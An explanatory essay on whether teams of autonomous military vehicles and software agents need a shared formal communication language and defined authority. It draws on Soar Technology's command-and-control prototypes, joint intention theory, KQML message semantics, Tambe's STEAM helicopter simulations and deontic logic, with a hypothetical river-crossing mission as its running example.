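# Shared communication languages and authority definitions for teams of autonomous military systems

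## The claim that autonomous teams need a common language and defined authority

Command and control is the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over assigned forces in pursuit of a mission. It developed around people, who share a language, training and common sense. Armed forces now also use uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, and headquarters software that makes plans and filters information, all bought from many makers. They expect these machines to work as teams under a few human commanders. How much the makers must agree on beforehand for such a team to work is an open question, and designers have answered it in very different ways.

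In this field, an agent is a software system, on a vehicle or in a headquarters, that chooses actions to achieve goals. It need not be fully independent of people. *Autonomous Systems*, a volume Williams and Scharre edited for NATO's Allied Command Transformation, presents autonomy as a capability that a system has within an arrangement of organisations, policies and human control.

In *An Intelligent Interface-Agent Framework for Supervisory Command and Control*, Wood, Zaientz and colleagues (2004) at Soar Technology, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, claimed that there must be one common, well-defined language wherever the US Department of Defense uses autonomous systems. It would cover messages between people and agents as well as between agents. They also wanted a rigorous definition of authority, permission, obligation and jointly held goals. They rejected leaving cooperation unspecified,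 writing that "depending on acceptable results to emerge from independently-designed systems is not good enough".

In this claim, authority is the recognised power to create, change or cancel duties and permissions for another agent. A permission covers what an agent may do, an obligation what it must do, and a prohibition what it must not do. A team differs from a set of machines with the same target because its members hold a joint goal, which includes a duty to tell each other when the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted.

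### Supervision and commander's intent

When Soar Technology began this work, it typically took several people to control a single uncrewed platform. The company wanted one person to control several platforms. *Using Intelligent Agents to Control Teams of Robotic or Simulated Entities* (Wood and Zaientz, 2004) described this change as recasting robot control as supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits, watches progress and intervenes, while machines carry out the steps. Because the commander no longer steers the machines, control depends almost entirely on the words, symbols or map clicks that commander and machine exchange.

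Commanders often tell subordinates only their intent, meaning the purpose of an operation and the result they want. The subordinate adds the local context, asks about anything missing, and works out a plan. Wood and colleagues observed that experienced soldiers go from intent to action very directly, and that this step is hard to automate. A person directing a robot, however, had to specify each detail. The workload was worst when plans kept changing, because the person had to specify the details again after every change. Coordinating two machines, such as one that finds a target and one that fires on it, added more work.

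The group aimed to let commanders direct robots much as they direct people, in military terms instead of robot-control terms. The later argument relies heavily on this aim. A machine that only receives waypoints doesn't need a definition of obligation, but one that receives a goal has to work out the rest itself, so someone has to define what the goal obliges it to do and what it may do along the way.

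### A command staff made of software

The project was called Cooperative Interface Agents for Networked Command, Control and Communications. The US Army paid for it as part of the research around Future Combat Systems, a programme that planned mixed units of soldiers and robots. Much of the equipment did not exist yet and the Army had not finished the doctrine for using it, which limited how realistic any test could be.

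Wood and colleagues modelled their software on a commander's staff. Human staffs supply information, anticipate needs, recommend courses of action, prepare orders and supervise their execution. The designers divided this work among three classes of agent:

- The tasking agent helps the commander issue orders. It proposes a plan, asks about anything ambiguous, and after approval translates the order into commands for the next level down.
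- The coordinating agent handles communication within and between levels of command, from radio frequencies and call signs to the timing of an attack by several units.
- The monitoring agent gathers, filters and ranks reports, so that a routine "okay" from one unit does not distract a commander whose other unit is under ambush.

The design also included more specialised agents. Some would match a request for a sensor or a weapon to the best available platform, so the commander could ask for a capability without naming a vehicle. Others, which the team called stringers, would each handle the protocols and data formats of one feed and translate between it and the rest of the system. Much of this was planned for the future, and the working prototype covered a small part of it.

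The designers built the agents on Soar, a general framework for programs that reason and act. They used a message format compatible with the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents' standards for communication between software agents. They based the meanings of the messages on joint intention theory, a formal account of what it means for several agents to hold a goal jointly. An ontology, a machine-readable dictionary of vehicles, sensors and weapons, gave the agents a shared vocabulary.

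The first phase of the project involved one ground vehicle and one drone. The ground vehicle had orders to find and destroy a suspected enemy. It tasked the drone with locating the target, received the coordinates, and checked with a human operator before firing. In the project's final report, *Cooperative Interface Agents for Networked Command, Control, and Communications*, Wood, Zaientz and Lickteig (2006) recalled that even in scenarios this simple, patterns of communication between agents could quickly become unwieldy. They also concluded that the Foundation's standard was a good base but could not by itself meet the needs of military systems.

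### The assault on the walled compound

The 2004 demonstration took place in a military simulator. A company of the planned mixed force had to breach a walled urban compound and secure it. Drones first moved to reconnaissance positions, ground vehicles moved up to the wall, and the force then broke through and assaulted. The clearest view of the agents at work comes from the way they assigned a drone:

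1. The commander's plan gives a point to watch and a general type of sensor, without naming an aircraft.
2. The tasking agent queries a directory of available vehicles and the ontology, and picks a drone with the right sensor.
3. It passes the goal and the chosen drone to the coordinating agent.
4. The coordinating agent sends the drone specific movement commands.
5. The drone flies to its position and sends back status and sensor reports by way of the monitoring agent.
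6. If the drone cannot finish the task, the coordinating agent reports this to the tasking agent, which assigns another drone or tells the commander that the plan has a problem.

Given a general request, the system sent a suitable machine to the right place. When it lost a drone, it assigned a new one to the task, and the commander did not have to rebuild the plan by hand. It could also assign vehicles to routes, issue requests for fire and change the rules of engagement.

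The prototype is much weaker evidence for the claim about language and authority. Wood and colleagues described its functionality as very narrow and its tactics as not necessarily the best. One team built all the agents on one framework, so the prototype did not test the problem the claim addresses, which is coordinating machines whose builders did not consult each other. Nobody ran the same assault with independently designed agents, which might have failed, or with a simpler message format, which might have worked just as well.

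In the six steps above, only the members of the software staff exchange goals. The drone receives movement commands and sends reports. When a drone drops out, a central agent detects the loss and picks a replacement without involving the other drones. A simple dispatching program with an up-to-date list of aircraft could plausibly have done the same without any notion of a joint goal.

The claim about authority had even less support in 2004, when the formal treatment of permission and obligation was still a planned extension to the meanings of the messages. Two years later, Wood and colleagues reported that they had made the extension and implemented a protocol based on it, and they repeated the original claim in almost the same words. By then they had tested the prototype with nine US Army officers in a similar simulated assault, and all but one completed the mission. But this was a usability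 test, and it again did not compare the prototype with a rival system. The simulated enemy stayed in a fixed defensive posture, the map always showed the enemy's true positions, and an assistant operated the controls for the officers.

The later version shows why authority needs attention even in so small a case. The tasking agent now asks the user to approve the choice of drone before the first one flies. If that drone fails, the agent assigns another, and Wood and colleagues describe no second approval at that step. Perhaps approval of the first drone should extend to its replacement, since the task is the same and time is short, but the officers had mixed feelings about automatic re-tasking. Either rule is workable. A designer has to choose one, though, and two designers who never spoke might well choose differently.

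### Why the group thought agreement was necessary

Without a comparison, the claim has to rest on argument. Wood and colleagues called it one of several "initial claims" from their research. The case for it is stronger than the demonstration alone suggests.

A message can have an effect its sender did not intend, because the receiver interprets it in its own context and may, for instance, disbelieve a sender it does not trust. Such effects are less likely if the designers fix in advance what a request or a promise commits each side to. Set patterns of conversation, like those people follow in organisations, also give agents fewer possibilities to reason about and let them form expectations of each other. These patterns have to reflect who has authority over whom, because an order calls for a different reply than a request from a neighbour.

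The group also thought that armed forces were an unusually good place to try this. They already run on explicit permissions, prohibitions and responsibilities, so a designer can borrow the structure of an existing chain of command instead of inventing one. I*t* is a fair point, though it sits awkwardly with what the same authors say about intent. Field manuals work because the people who read them fill in what the manuals leave out. A designer who turns a chain of command into formal definitions has to supply the missing parts, and another designer may supply different ones. (The published definitions of message types had themselves drifted apart by 2004, as the authors complained.)

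The argument most strongly supports the claim that somebody must settle these questions before the machines are deployed. It does not establish that every builder must settle them in the same formal language. Establishing that would require cases in which teams failed because they had less agreement, and the project did not look for any.

### A river crossing

A hypothetical mission illustrates the points of dispute. A commander orders two aircraft from different makers and a ground robot to watch a river crossing. A village on the far bank is a closed zone, which the machines may not enter without the commander's permission. One aircraft watches the road north of the village, the other watches the road to the south, and the robot stays by the near bank.

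Then the northern aircraft goes down. The surviving aircraft could cover both roads, but the shorter route between them runs over the village. Before the commander can decide, the radio link drops. A second commander, from a neighbouring unit, can still reach the surviving aircraft and asks it to watch over his own convoy.

A human scout in this position would know roughly what to do, but the machines have only what their builders gave them, so it matters how far those builders agreed.

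The rival manufacturers may have agreed only on a message format. Each machine can then read the others' messages, so a position report or a map of the closed zone arrives intact. Such an agreement is a considerable achievement among rivals, but it doesn't resolve most of the mission's difficulties.

If makers agree on what a message means, it commits each machine to the same thing. Otherwise, one maker might take "watch" to mean continuous video and another might take it to mean a pass every ten minutes. "Unless permitted" leaves open who can give permission, whether it lapses, and whether permission given to an aircraft that is then lost passes to the surviving one. Makers do not strictly need a single format for this, because a translator can convert between two formats if their messages have a common meaning.

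A further level of agreement, on the rules of teamwork, covers the machines' obligations to each other. If the robot sees the northern aircraft fall, these rules require it to tell the survivor. The survivor also knows from the rules whether it must now take over the northern road, and whether it can accept the second commander's request while it still has a duty to the first.

Wood and colleagues similarly separated the syntax of a language from its semantics, and both from the interaction protocols that govern a whole exchange. They also separated the content of a message, such as the road to be watched, from its performative, which marks it as a request, a promise or a report. The content of the second commander's message is clear enough, but what the aircraft should do depends on whether the message is an order or only a request.

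People have not agreed on the vocabulary among themselves either. *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026) argues that military planners still blur the distinctions between automatic systems, which carry out fixed responses, remote systems, which a human operates from a distance, and autonomous systems, which select their own actions. If the surviving aircraft was labelled "autonomous" but depended on a remote operator, the commander would find out when the link dropped. It would be worse to discover that an aircraft labelled "remotely operated" could pick its own targets. The essay proposes a standard doctrinal lexicon that specifies, among other things, where the authority to decide lies. It contains no measurements, and a lexicon for people is much more modest than a formal language for machines, but it suggests that the part of the 2004 claim about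 definitions is still current.

### The rival positions

The remark about emergent results applies most strongly to machines that cooperate without prior agreement. Most of the alternatives involve some agreement beforehand, and the dispute over them is about how much is enough.

- Supporters of an order language would restrict the vocabulary and grammar of military orders and reports until people and machines can both read them, without prescribing how an agent reasons about its goals.
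- Supporters of message standards would fix the format of data and commands and the sequence in which systems exchange them, and leave each system's behaviour to its builder.
- Others would put the burden on an orchestrator, software that takes the commander's instruction and assigns tasks to vehicles that were not designed to work together, translating for each one as needed.
- Researchers on ad hoc teamwork want agents that can join strangers on a task and cooperate with no prior agreement at all, by observing what their teammates do and adapting to it.

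These approaches overlap. The stringer agents in the 2004 design were translators, and its tasking agent assigned work much as an orchestrator does. The remaining disagreement between Soar Technology and the orchestrator's supporters is therefore over whether the vehicles under the orchestrator need their own shared understanding of duty and permission. In the river mission, the vehicles would have to rely on that understanding as soon as the link dropped.

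## A formal language built on joint goals

Wood and colleagues took the meanings of their messages from joint intention theory. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) presents the theory as an explanation of how a group can act as a team. The theory provides the strongest case for a shared formal language, because a designer who defines exactly what it means to hold a goal jointly can derive from that definition which messages a team needs and when a member has to send one.

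### Messages as actions

The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle pointed out that people often do something by speaking. An officer who says "I order you to hold" gives an order by saying it. Philosophers call such utterances speech acts. Different speech acts can share the same proposition. For example, a speaker can report that an aircraft is watching the northern road, ask whether it is, request that it do so, or promise that it will. Agent communication languages therefore separate a message's performative, which is the kind of speech act it performs, from its content.

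The best-known language of this kind in the mid-1990s was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, or KQML. Suppose the robot in the river mission wants to know whether the southern aircraft is at its post. It could send this message:

```
(ask-if
  :sender      robot
  :receiver    southern-aircraft
  :content     "watching(southern_aircraft, south_road)"
  :language    Prolog
  :ontology    river-crossing
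  :reply-with  id1)
```

The performative `ask-if` marks the message as a yes-or-no question. The content is a statement in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the ontology field names the dictionary that defines "watching" and "south_road". The aircraft would answer with the performative `tell` and repeat the label `id1` so the robot can match the answer to the question. Soar Technology's messages were compatible with the format of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which has nearly the same layout. That format uses `query-if` and `inform` in place of `ask-if` and `tell`, and adds fields for the protocol and the conversation that a message belongs to.

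Two makers could adopt this layout and still disagree about what `tell` commits a machine to. In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, Smith and Cohen complained in 1996 that KQML had no precise semantics, so designers could not be certain they read a performative as its author meant it. Labrou and Finin addressed this gap in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* by defining conditions that must hold before and after each performative is used. Before using `tell`, an agent must believe the content and know that the receiver wants to know about it. Afterwards, the receiver knows that the sender believes the content.

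These conditions suit answers to questions much better than they suit a warning from the robot that sees the northern aircraft fall, because nobody has asked that robot anything. Its warning is not a proper `tell` unless the southern aircraft has indicated that it wants such news. The definition also gives the robot no reason to send the warning, so that reason has to come from what the machines are doing together.

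### The convoy

Levesque and colleagues illustrated the problem with an example of two drivers, in which A leads the way until B knows how to get home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, his intention has become pointless and he can speed away without telling B, because neither has agreed to tell the other. Likewise, B can pull over to enjoy the scenery when he recognises his own street.

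The arrangement is fragile even when this doesn't happen. If B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. B can foresee this and may be reluctant to stop when he needs to. Levesque and colleagues write that "individual intentions do not a convoy make." Aircraft have the same difficulty. If one turns away from its road, its neighbour can't tell whether it is avoiding fire, going home to refuel or giving up the task.

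### Defining a joint goal

The theory describes agents by their beliefs and goals. A designer can use these words of a program without any view about whether it has a mind. Smith and Cohen treated the formulas as a specification for the agents' behaviour, and did not expect the agents themselves to manipulate them. The notation is compact:

- BEL x p means that agent x believes p, and GOAL x p that p follows from x's goals.
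- ◇p means that p will be true at some point, and □¬p that p will never be true.
- UNTIL a b means that b stays true at least until a becomes true.

The definition starts with a single agent. An agent that holds a persistent goal keeps it for as long as there is a point in doing so:

```
PGOAL x p q  =  GOAL x ◇p  ∧  BEL x ¬p
             ∧  UNTIL [BEL x ¬q  ∨  BEL x p  ∨  BEL x □¬p]
                      (GOAL x ◇p)
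```

In plain words, x wants p to become true and believes p is currently false. The agent x keeps wanting this at least until it believes that p has been achieved, that p is impossible, or that q no longer holds. The condition q is the reason for having the goal. If an aircraft watches a road because its commander ordered it to, q means that the order still stands.

The obvious way to extend this to a team is to treat the team as one large agent, and to write "x and y mutually believe" wherever the definition has "x believes". Mutual belief is more than two agents happening to believe the same thing. Kumar (2006), in *A Formal Semantics of Teamwork and Multi-agent Conversations*, defines it in two lines:

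```
BMB x y p  =  BEL x (p  ∧  BMB y x p)
MB x y p   =  BMB x y p  ∧  BMB y x p
```

BMB is mutual belief from one agent's side. It holds for agent x when x believes p and believes that BMB holds for agent y. Because BMB appears in its own definition, it expands into an endless series: x believes p, x believes that y believes p, x believes that y believes that x believes p, and so on. MB requires BMB to hold for both agents. Two aircraft may each have seen that a bridge is down and still lack mutual belief if neither knows that the other saw it.

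Treating the team as one agent doesn't work, however. Suppose the robot alone discovers that the goal is impossible. It must drop the goal, because an agent's goals have to be compatible with its beliefs. But the simple definition requires both agents to keep the goal until they *mutually* believe it is impossible, so by that definition the two never had a joint goal. The definition would cover only teams whose members can't learn anything privately, and almost no real team is like that. Letting members drop the goal as soon as mutual belief lapses would be no better, because any moment of doubt about the others would dissolve the team.

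Levesque and colleagues solved this by requiring less of each member. A team member needs only a weak achievement goal, here in the version that Smith and Cohen use. SHARE is shorthand for believing something and wanting it to become mutually believed:

```
SHARE x y p  =  BEL x p  ∧  GOAL x ◇(MB x y p)

WAG x y p q  =  [¬BEL x p  ∧  GOAL x ◇p]
             ∨  SHARE x y p
             ∨  SHARE x y □¬p
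             ∨  SHARE x y ¬q
```

Either x is still pursuing p, or x has found out that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and wants to make that mutually believed with y. (The 1990 version left out the line about irrelevance.) The joint goal, which the theory calls a joint persistent goal, then follows:

```
JPG x y p q  =  MB x y ¬p
             ∧  MB x y (GOAL x ◇p  ∧  GOAL y ◇p)
             ∧  UNTIL [MB x y p  ∨  MB x y □¬p  ∨  MB x y ¬q]
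                      MB x y (WAG x y p q  ∧  WAG y x p q)
```

The agents mutually believe that p is not yet true and that they both want it to be. Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they also mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal. Each therefore has to allow that the other may have learned that one of these holds and be about to report it.

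### Why a member has to report what it learns

The duty to communicate follows from the definition in a few steps, rather than being stated as a separate rule. Suppose the robot and the southern aircraft have a joint goal p, and the robot privately comes to believe that p is impossible.

1. The robot can no longer have p as a goal, so the joint goal itself has ended.
2. The two do not yet mutually believe that p is impossible, so the UNTIL clause still applies and the robot must still have its weak goal.
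3. The robot can't satisfy the weak goal by pursuing p, and it doesn't believe that p is achieved. As long as the commander's order stands, it can satisfy it only by wanting to make the impossibility mutually believed.
4. This remains so until mutual belief exists. The robot therefore has a persistent goal of bringing it about.

Levesque and colleagues proved this on the condition that the robot doesn't change its mind about the impossibility. They also proved the corresponding result for an agent that privately discovers the goal has been achieved. Agents usually reach mutual belief by sending a message, though they may not need one if they are watching the same event together. The joint goal therefore gives the robot a reason to send a message, which the KQML definition of `tell` did not.

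The same definition covers a lost link. A member may not give up just because it suspects that another member has. It has to carry on until it knows the status of the goal itself. Levesque and colleagues defended this persistence as rational. An agent that carries on may waste effort, but its partner is committed to telling it if the task is hopeless, and the project would collapse if everyone quit at the first doubt. An aircraft that loses contact therefore keeps watching its road by default, though it may spend hours doing so after everyone else has stopped caring about that road.

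### Deriving request, agree, refuse and inform

Smith and Cohen used joint goals to define messages. They hold that agents communicate to form, maintain and disband teams. Their definitions need a stronger form of the weak goal, called a persistent weak achievement goal (PWAG). It has the same four alternatives as the weak goal but replaces GOAL with the persistent goal PGOAL, so the agent has to stick to whichever alternative applies.

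They define every message as an attempt. The sender has a result it hopes for and a smaller result that it insists on. Someone who asks a colleague to close a door hopes that the colleague will do it, but can only insist on having made the wish clear. If even that fails, the sender should try again. The four basic acts are then as follows:

- *Inform* (Smith and Cohen call it assert) is an attempt to get the receiver to believe that the sender believes the content. The sender insists on making its intention public.
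- *Request* is an attempt to get the receiver to do an action, and to do it because the sender wants it done. The sender insists on making its own commitment known.
- *Agree* (confirm, in their terms) informs the requester that the receiver has taken on the matching commitment.
- *Refuse* informs the requester that the receiver will never take it on.

A request commits the sender before it commits anyone else. If the sender later learns that the action is unnecessary, it has to tell the receiver, even if the receiver has not answered yet. The receiver can refuse for any reason. A refusal releases the sender from its obligations to that receiver, but the sender can still pursue the same end by other means.

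When the receiver agrees, the two commitments interlock:

```
PWAG x y (DONE y a) q
PWAG y x (DONE y a) [PWAG x y (DONE y a) q]
```

Here x is the requester, y the receiver and a the action. The requester's commitment is the reason for the receiver's, so if the requester withdraws, the receiver is free. Smith and Cohen proved that a request followed by an agreement creates a joint goal. Kumar later proved more generally that mutual belief in two interlocking commitments is sufficient for a joint goal, provided that the agents also mutually believe the goal is not yet achieved.

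Ending the team takes two messages. When the receiver reports that it has done the action and the requester believes the report, both can drop the goal of getting it done. The requester must then tell the receiver that it accepts the report, because until then they lack mutual belief that the action is done.

A maker who needs a new message type can build it from the system's small set of acts, which others already understand. Smith and Cohen built a counteroffer this way, from a refusal and an inform stating what the receiver would do if the sender changed its request. They also checked a well-known diagram by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores of how conversations about a task should run, and found that some of its transitions were correct, some incorrect and some missing. After an immediate refusal, for example, the requester doesn't have to withdraw the request, because no commitment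 remains. Such a check is hard to make on a protocol that consists only of a diagram.

The theory has gaps that matter to a military user. The proofs assume that agents are sincere, so they don't cover an enemy who sends false messages. Smith and Cohen also acknowledged that the theory handles desertion badly. If an agent agrees and then changes its mind, it has intuitively violated the joint goal, but the definitions imply that the joint goal never existed. Any definition based on mental states is also hard to check, because a partner can't look inside another maker's machine to see whether it holds the belief that its message implies.

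### The lost aircraft, message by message

In the river mission, let the joint goal be that the machines have watched both roads until dawn, each from its assigned post. The reason for the goal is that the commander's order stands. When the northern aircraft falls, the plan as agreed has become impossible. The basic definitions cover pairs of agents, so it is simplest to follow the robot and the southern aircraft:

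1. The robot sees the crash and sends an *inform* to the southern aircraft: the northern aircraft is down and the agreed plan can't succeed. It does this without asking the commander, because the joint goal already obliges it to.
2. The southern aircraft answers with an *inform* that it now believes this too. When the answer arrives, the old joint goal has no further hold on either machine. If no answer arrives, the robot sends its message again.
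3. The robot sends a *request* that the aircraft patrol both roads in turn until dawn, for as long as the commander's order stands. If the robot now learns that a landslide has closed the northern road, it must say so, even though the aircraft hasn't replied.
4. The aircraft sends an *agree*, and a new joint goal exists. If it is short of fuel, it can send a *refuse* instead, or a counteroffer to cover the northern road if the robot moves to where it can see the southern one.
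5. At dawn the aircraft sends an *inform* that it has finished, and the robot sends one to accept the report. The team disbands.

If the commander was also a party to the original joint goal, both machines must tell him about the crash. They can't do so while the link is down, but they keep the goal of telling him until the link returns.

The aircraft can't determine from these messages whether it may fly over the village, or whether the second commander's message about his convoy is an order or a request it may refuse. Levesque and colleagues noted that a better theory would let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a higher-priority one, but their theory has no priorities and doesn't define who may give orders to whom, so permission and authority need separate definitions.

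A builder could also get most of this behaviour from a single rule: if a neighbour crashes, tell the others and cover its road. For one foreseeable accident, writing such a rule takes less work than using a theory of joint goals. The argument for the theory is that builders don't foresee most accidents, and the best evidence for that comes from a team of simulated helicopters.

### STEAM and the simulated helicopters

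Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California wrote software pilots for a military training simulator. At first they coded coordination by hand, with a plan for each situation. This worked with two or three pilots. As the missions grew, the pilots failed in ways nobody had planned for. In one run, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. The group could add a plan for each failure only after seeing it happen.

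The alternative, which Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, described in 1997, was to give every pilot the same general model of teamwork. He called it STEAM. It consisted of 283 rules on top of Soar, the framework that Soar Technology later used, and it drew on joint intention theory, with some ideas from a related theory of shared plans. The rules do three main jobs:

- Before a team starts a task, its leader announces a commitment to it and the other members reply with theirs. Nobody sets off alone. If the replies don't arrive in time, the leader repeats the announcement.
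- A member who learns something that ends the task must tell the others before it stops. A pilot who sees tanks on the route broadcasts this, with their position, and the company evades them together.
- Each pilot monitors whether the members can still fulfil their roles. The designer states whether a task needs all of its roles or only one of them, and whether one role depends on another. If the loss of a role makes the task impossible, the team looks for a substitute.

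With these rules, almost all of the earlier failures disappeared from benchmark runs. When a scout crashed and no one could replace it, the company recognised the failure and returned to base instead of waiting as before.

STEAM's rules for finding a substitute leave much for the builder to decide. A pilot may not take over a lost role if the team depends on its current one. In the river mission the team needs both roads watched, so the southern aircraft's role is essential. Applied literally, the rules would bar that aircraft from taking the northern road. With no other candidate, the team would declare failure and go home. In the five steps above, which rest on the same theory, the aircraft patrols both roads instead. A designer could get that result from STEAM by defining the roles differently. But two makers could both implement joint intention theory correctly and still build machines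 that do opposite things after the crash.

### When a message is worth sending

A team that announced every change in its beliefs would fill the radio channel, and in a war each transmission can give away a position. Tambe therefore had each pilot compare the cost of a message with the cost of staying silent. For news that ends a task, the pilot sends the message only if

```
τ · Cmt  >  Cc
```

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, Cmt is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and Cc is the cost of sending the message. Pilots flying in good visibility don't announce that they have passed a waypoint, because everyone can see it and little harm follows if someone doesn't. They do announce enemy tanks. The others have probably seen the tanks too, but a mistake would be very costly.

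Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot estimates a 0.6 probability that the southern aircraft missed the crash, and that an unwatched road has a cost of 10 and a transmission a cost of 2. The expected cost of silence is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 2, so the robot reports the crash. If transmitting would reveal the robot's hiding place and raise the cost of transmission to 8, it stays silent. STEAM used only the values low, medium and high, and took the costs from knowledge of each mission.

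The robot may also be unsure what it saw. If δ is the probability that the event really ends the task, and Cn the nuisance of a false alarm, the condition becomes

```
δ · τ · Cmt  >  Cc + (1 − δ) · Cn
```

A pilot that is too unsure to declare the task over can send a weaker message, saying that the task is under threat.

Tambe argued that this selectiveness is compatible with joint intention theory, because the theory requires a commitment to reach mutual belief but doesn't require a message if the team probably has that belief already. This reading is reasonable, but the original definition keeps a team together until its members agree on the status of the goal, whereas a STEAM pilot may stop when it estimates that they probably agree.

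To test the rule, Tambe compared *balanced* teams, which used it, with *cautious* teams, which always communicated, and *reckless* teams, which communicated very little. He ran a company of four attack helicopters under six conditions, including a shared radio channel, a higher penalty for communicating and poor visibility. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission in all six. The balanced team sent fewer messages when the penalty was higher and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages for the same work. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions because it never sent one important message.

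The gap widened as the teams grew. Tambe ran each team on a single workstation, and the cautious team could no longer run in real time with more than six attack helicopters, or with more than seven in a second mission that included transports and escorts. In that second mission, the reckless team once succeeded with only one or two messages, which suggests that the balanced team was still sending more than it needed to. But unlike the reckless team, the balanced team coped when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

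He also measured how much of STEAM carried over to new tasks:

| Domain | Largest team | STEAM rules used | Share reused from the first domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack helicopters | 8 | 283 | (first use) |
| Transport and escort | 16 | 283 | 100% |
| Simulated soccer | 11 | 110 | 38% |

The transport teams needed no new rules for coordination. The soccer players reused fewer of the existing rules because they often couldn't recognise what their teammates were doing. The helicopter teams also took part in about ten simulated military exercises, where expert pilots set the missions and gave favourable evaluations.

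This is better evidence than Soar Technology had in 2004, since the teams faced unplanned events and Tambe varied at least one part of the design. It supports giving agents an explicit model of their joint goals, but gives much less support to a common language. The same group wrote all the pilots, and the pilots estimated what information their teammates had by assuming that everyone nearby had identical sensors, which machines from rival makers would not have. Their messages followed a private format, and Tambe noted that a generic communication language might be necessary if STEAM agents had to communicate with others. When members chose different next steps, the team followed the leader's choice.

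Kumar came closer to the language Wood and colleagues had in mind. STEAM's programmers had written rules that followed the theory's predictions, so a gap remained between the logic and the program. Kumar designed a programming language, STAPLE, whose basic terms include communicative acts and commitments between agents. The programmer states the joint action, and an interpreter works out the coordination and the messages. Kumar tried STAPLE on software brokers that had to recover when one of them failed, and it reproduced the behaviour of an earlier, explicitly coded system. Kumar also tried it on a simulated game in which people and agents cooperate.

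Kumar's interpreter lacks some features that the river mission needs. Watching a road means keeping something true over time, which he calls a maintenance goal. He defined such goals formally but did not implement them. The interpreter also requires the team's membership to be known when a message is sent, so it doesn't cover a radio broadcast to whoever is listening.

### When messages may not arrive

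A team needs mutual belief both to form a joint goal and to end it, but no number of messages over an unreliable radio can guarantee mutual belief. Suppose some exchange between the robot and the aircraft did guarantee it. The last message might not arrive, and its sender can't tell whether it did, so the exchange would have to work without that message. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, so the exchange would have to work with no messages at all. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after two generals who must attack together but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture.

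Levesque and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that agents can always eventually reach the correct mutual belief. Tambe called the problem notoriously difficult, citing work by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, and left it for later.

The theory only requires an agent to *want* mutual belief. The robot keeps transmitting and the aircraft keeps watching, which is sensible whether or not they ever reach agreement. This helps in practice, but the logical problem remains because an agent can't have a goal that it believes impossible. A robot that understood the argument about the two generals would have to give up on mutual belief, and the definition of a joint goal would then fail for the same reason as the simple version.

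A better reply uses the condition q, which Levesque and colleagues pointed out can include an expiry date. If the machines agree at the start that their joint goal lapses at dawn, then when dawn comes each knows that the other knows it too, and they need no message. Their clocks have to agree closely enough, and they have to make the agreement while communication is good. This is often realistic for a military team, because its members can settle such terms before they leave the base. An expiry date would also limit how long an aircraft with a lost link keeps a pointless watch.

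Designers can also settle for less than certainty. On Kumar's account, a single message can establish mutual belief by default, without a confirmation. An agent that sends a message over a normally reliable channel assumes that it got through unless something suggests otherwise. Such a team will sometimes be wrong, and how much that matters depends on the task. A late start to the aircraft's double patrol leaves a road unwatched for a few minutes, but people may die if half a force assaults a compound while the other half waits for confirmation. A simpler message format sent over the same radio would have the same limit.

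## Formal definitions of authority, permission and obligation

Whether the surviving aircraft may cross the village and whether it must obey the second commander both depend on who may impose a duty and who may lift one, so joint goals can't settle either question.

The best argument for the second half of the 2004 claim is that aircraft can read a message the same way and still respond differently. Suppose one maker builds aircraft that obey any officer with a valid radio key, and another builds aircraft that obey only the officer who launched them. If a different officer with a valid key orders both kinds to a convoy, the first kind goes and the second stays. The commander who launched the aircraft that left gets no warning, because nothing malfunctioned.

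### The logic of obligation

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what an agent may, must and must not do. Its modern form goes back to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who published on it in 1951. The standard version starts from one operator, O, and defines prohibition and permission from it:

```
O a                 a is obligatory
F a  =  O ¬a        a is prohibited (not doing a is obligatory)
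P a  =  ¬O ¬a       a is permitted (not doing a isn't obligatory)
```

It also has two principles that matter for machines. If an action is obligatory, so is everything it entails. No action is both obligatory and prohibited (O a → ¬O ¬a).

In this logic, an action is permitted if it isn't prohibited. A designer may want a stronger definition, under which an aircraft may do only what somebody has expressly allowed. If the orders don't mention landing on the far bank to save fuel, the aircraft may land there under the weaker definition but not under the stronger one. Soar Technology leaned towards the weaker definition in a later project, the Intelligent Control Framework, which gave vehicles as much autonomy as possible by default and let a user or supervising agent restrict particular behaviours. DeKoven and Murphy reported in *A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous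 Systems* (2006) that the Intelligent Control Framework implemented deontic reasoning more completely than the company's earlier system. They also held that some functions, such as the decision to open fire, should never be fully automatic.

The standard logic fails on a common kind of military rule, one that says what to do if another rule is broken. Suppose an aircraft must not fly over a village, but if it does, it must stay above 3,000 metres. If the aircraft strays over the village, it is then obliged to fly over the village above 3,000 metres. Doing that entails flying over the village, so by the first principle flying over the village is obligatory. It is also prohibited, and the second principle does not allow it to be both. Philosophers call this the paradox of gentle murder, after a rule that forbids murder but requires anyone who murders to do it gently. Later logics avoid the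 problem by making each obligation relative to a set of circumstances, but they are harder to reason with, and two makers could choose different ones.

### Who the duty is owed to

Wood and colleagues had a more practical complaint. The bare formula O a doesn't identify the agent that must act. Writers often add the agent, but even then the formula leaves out the party for whom it must act, and what it must do once it has succeeded or failed. The group therefore planned an operator with three places:

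```
(OBLIGATED x y a)       x must do a for y
```

They tied this operator to joint intention theory. An agent under an obligation has to perform the action and then reach mutual belief with the other party about whether it succeeded. They explained the connection in words. In the notation for joint goals, one way to write it is

```
(OBLIGATED x y a)  =  O [ PWAG x y (DONE x a) q ]
```

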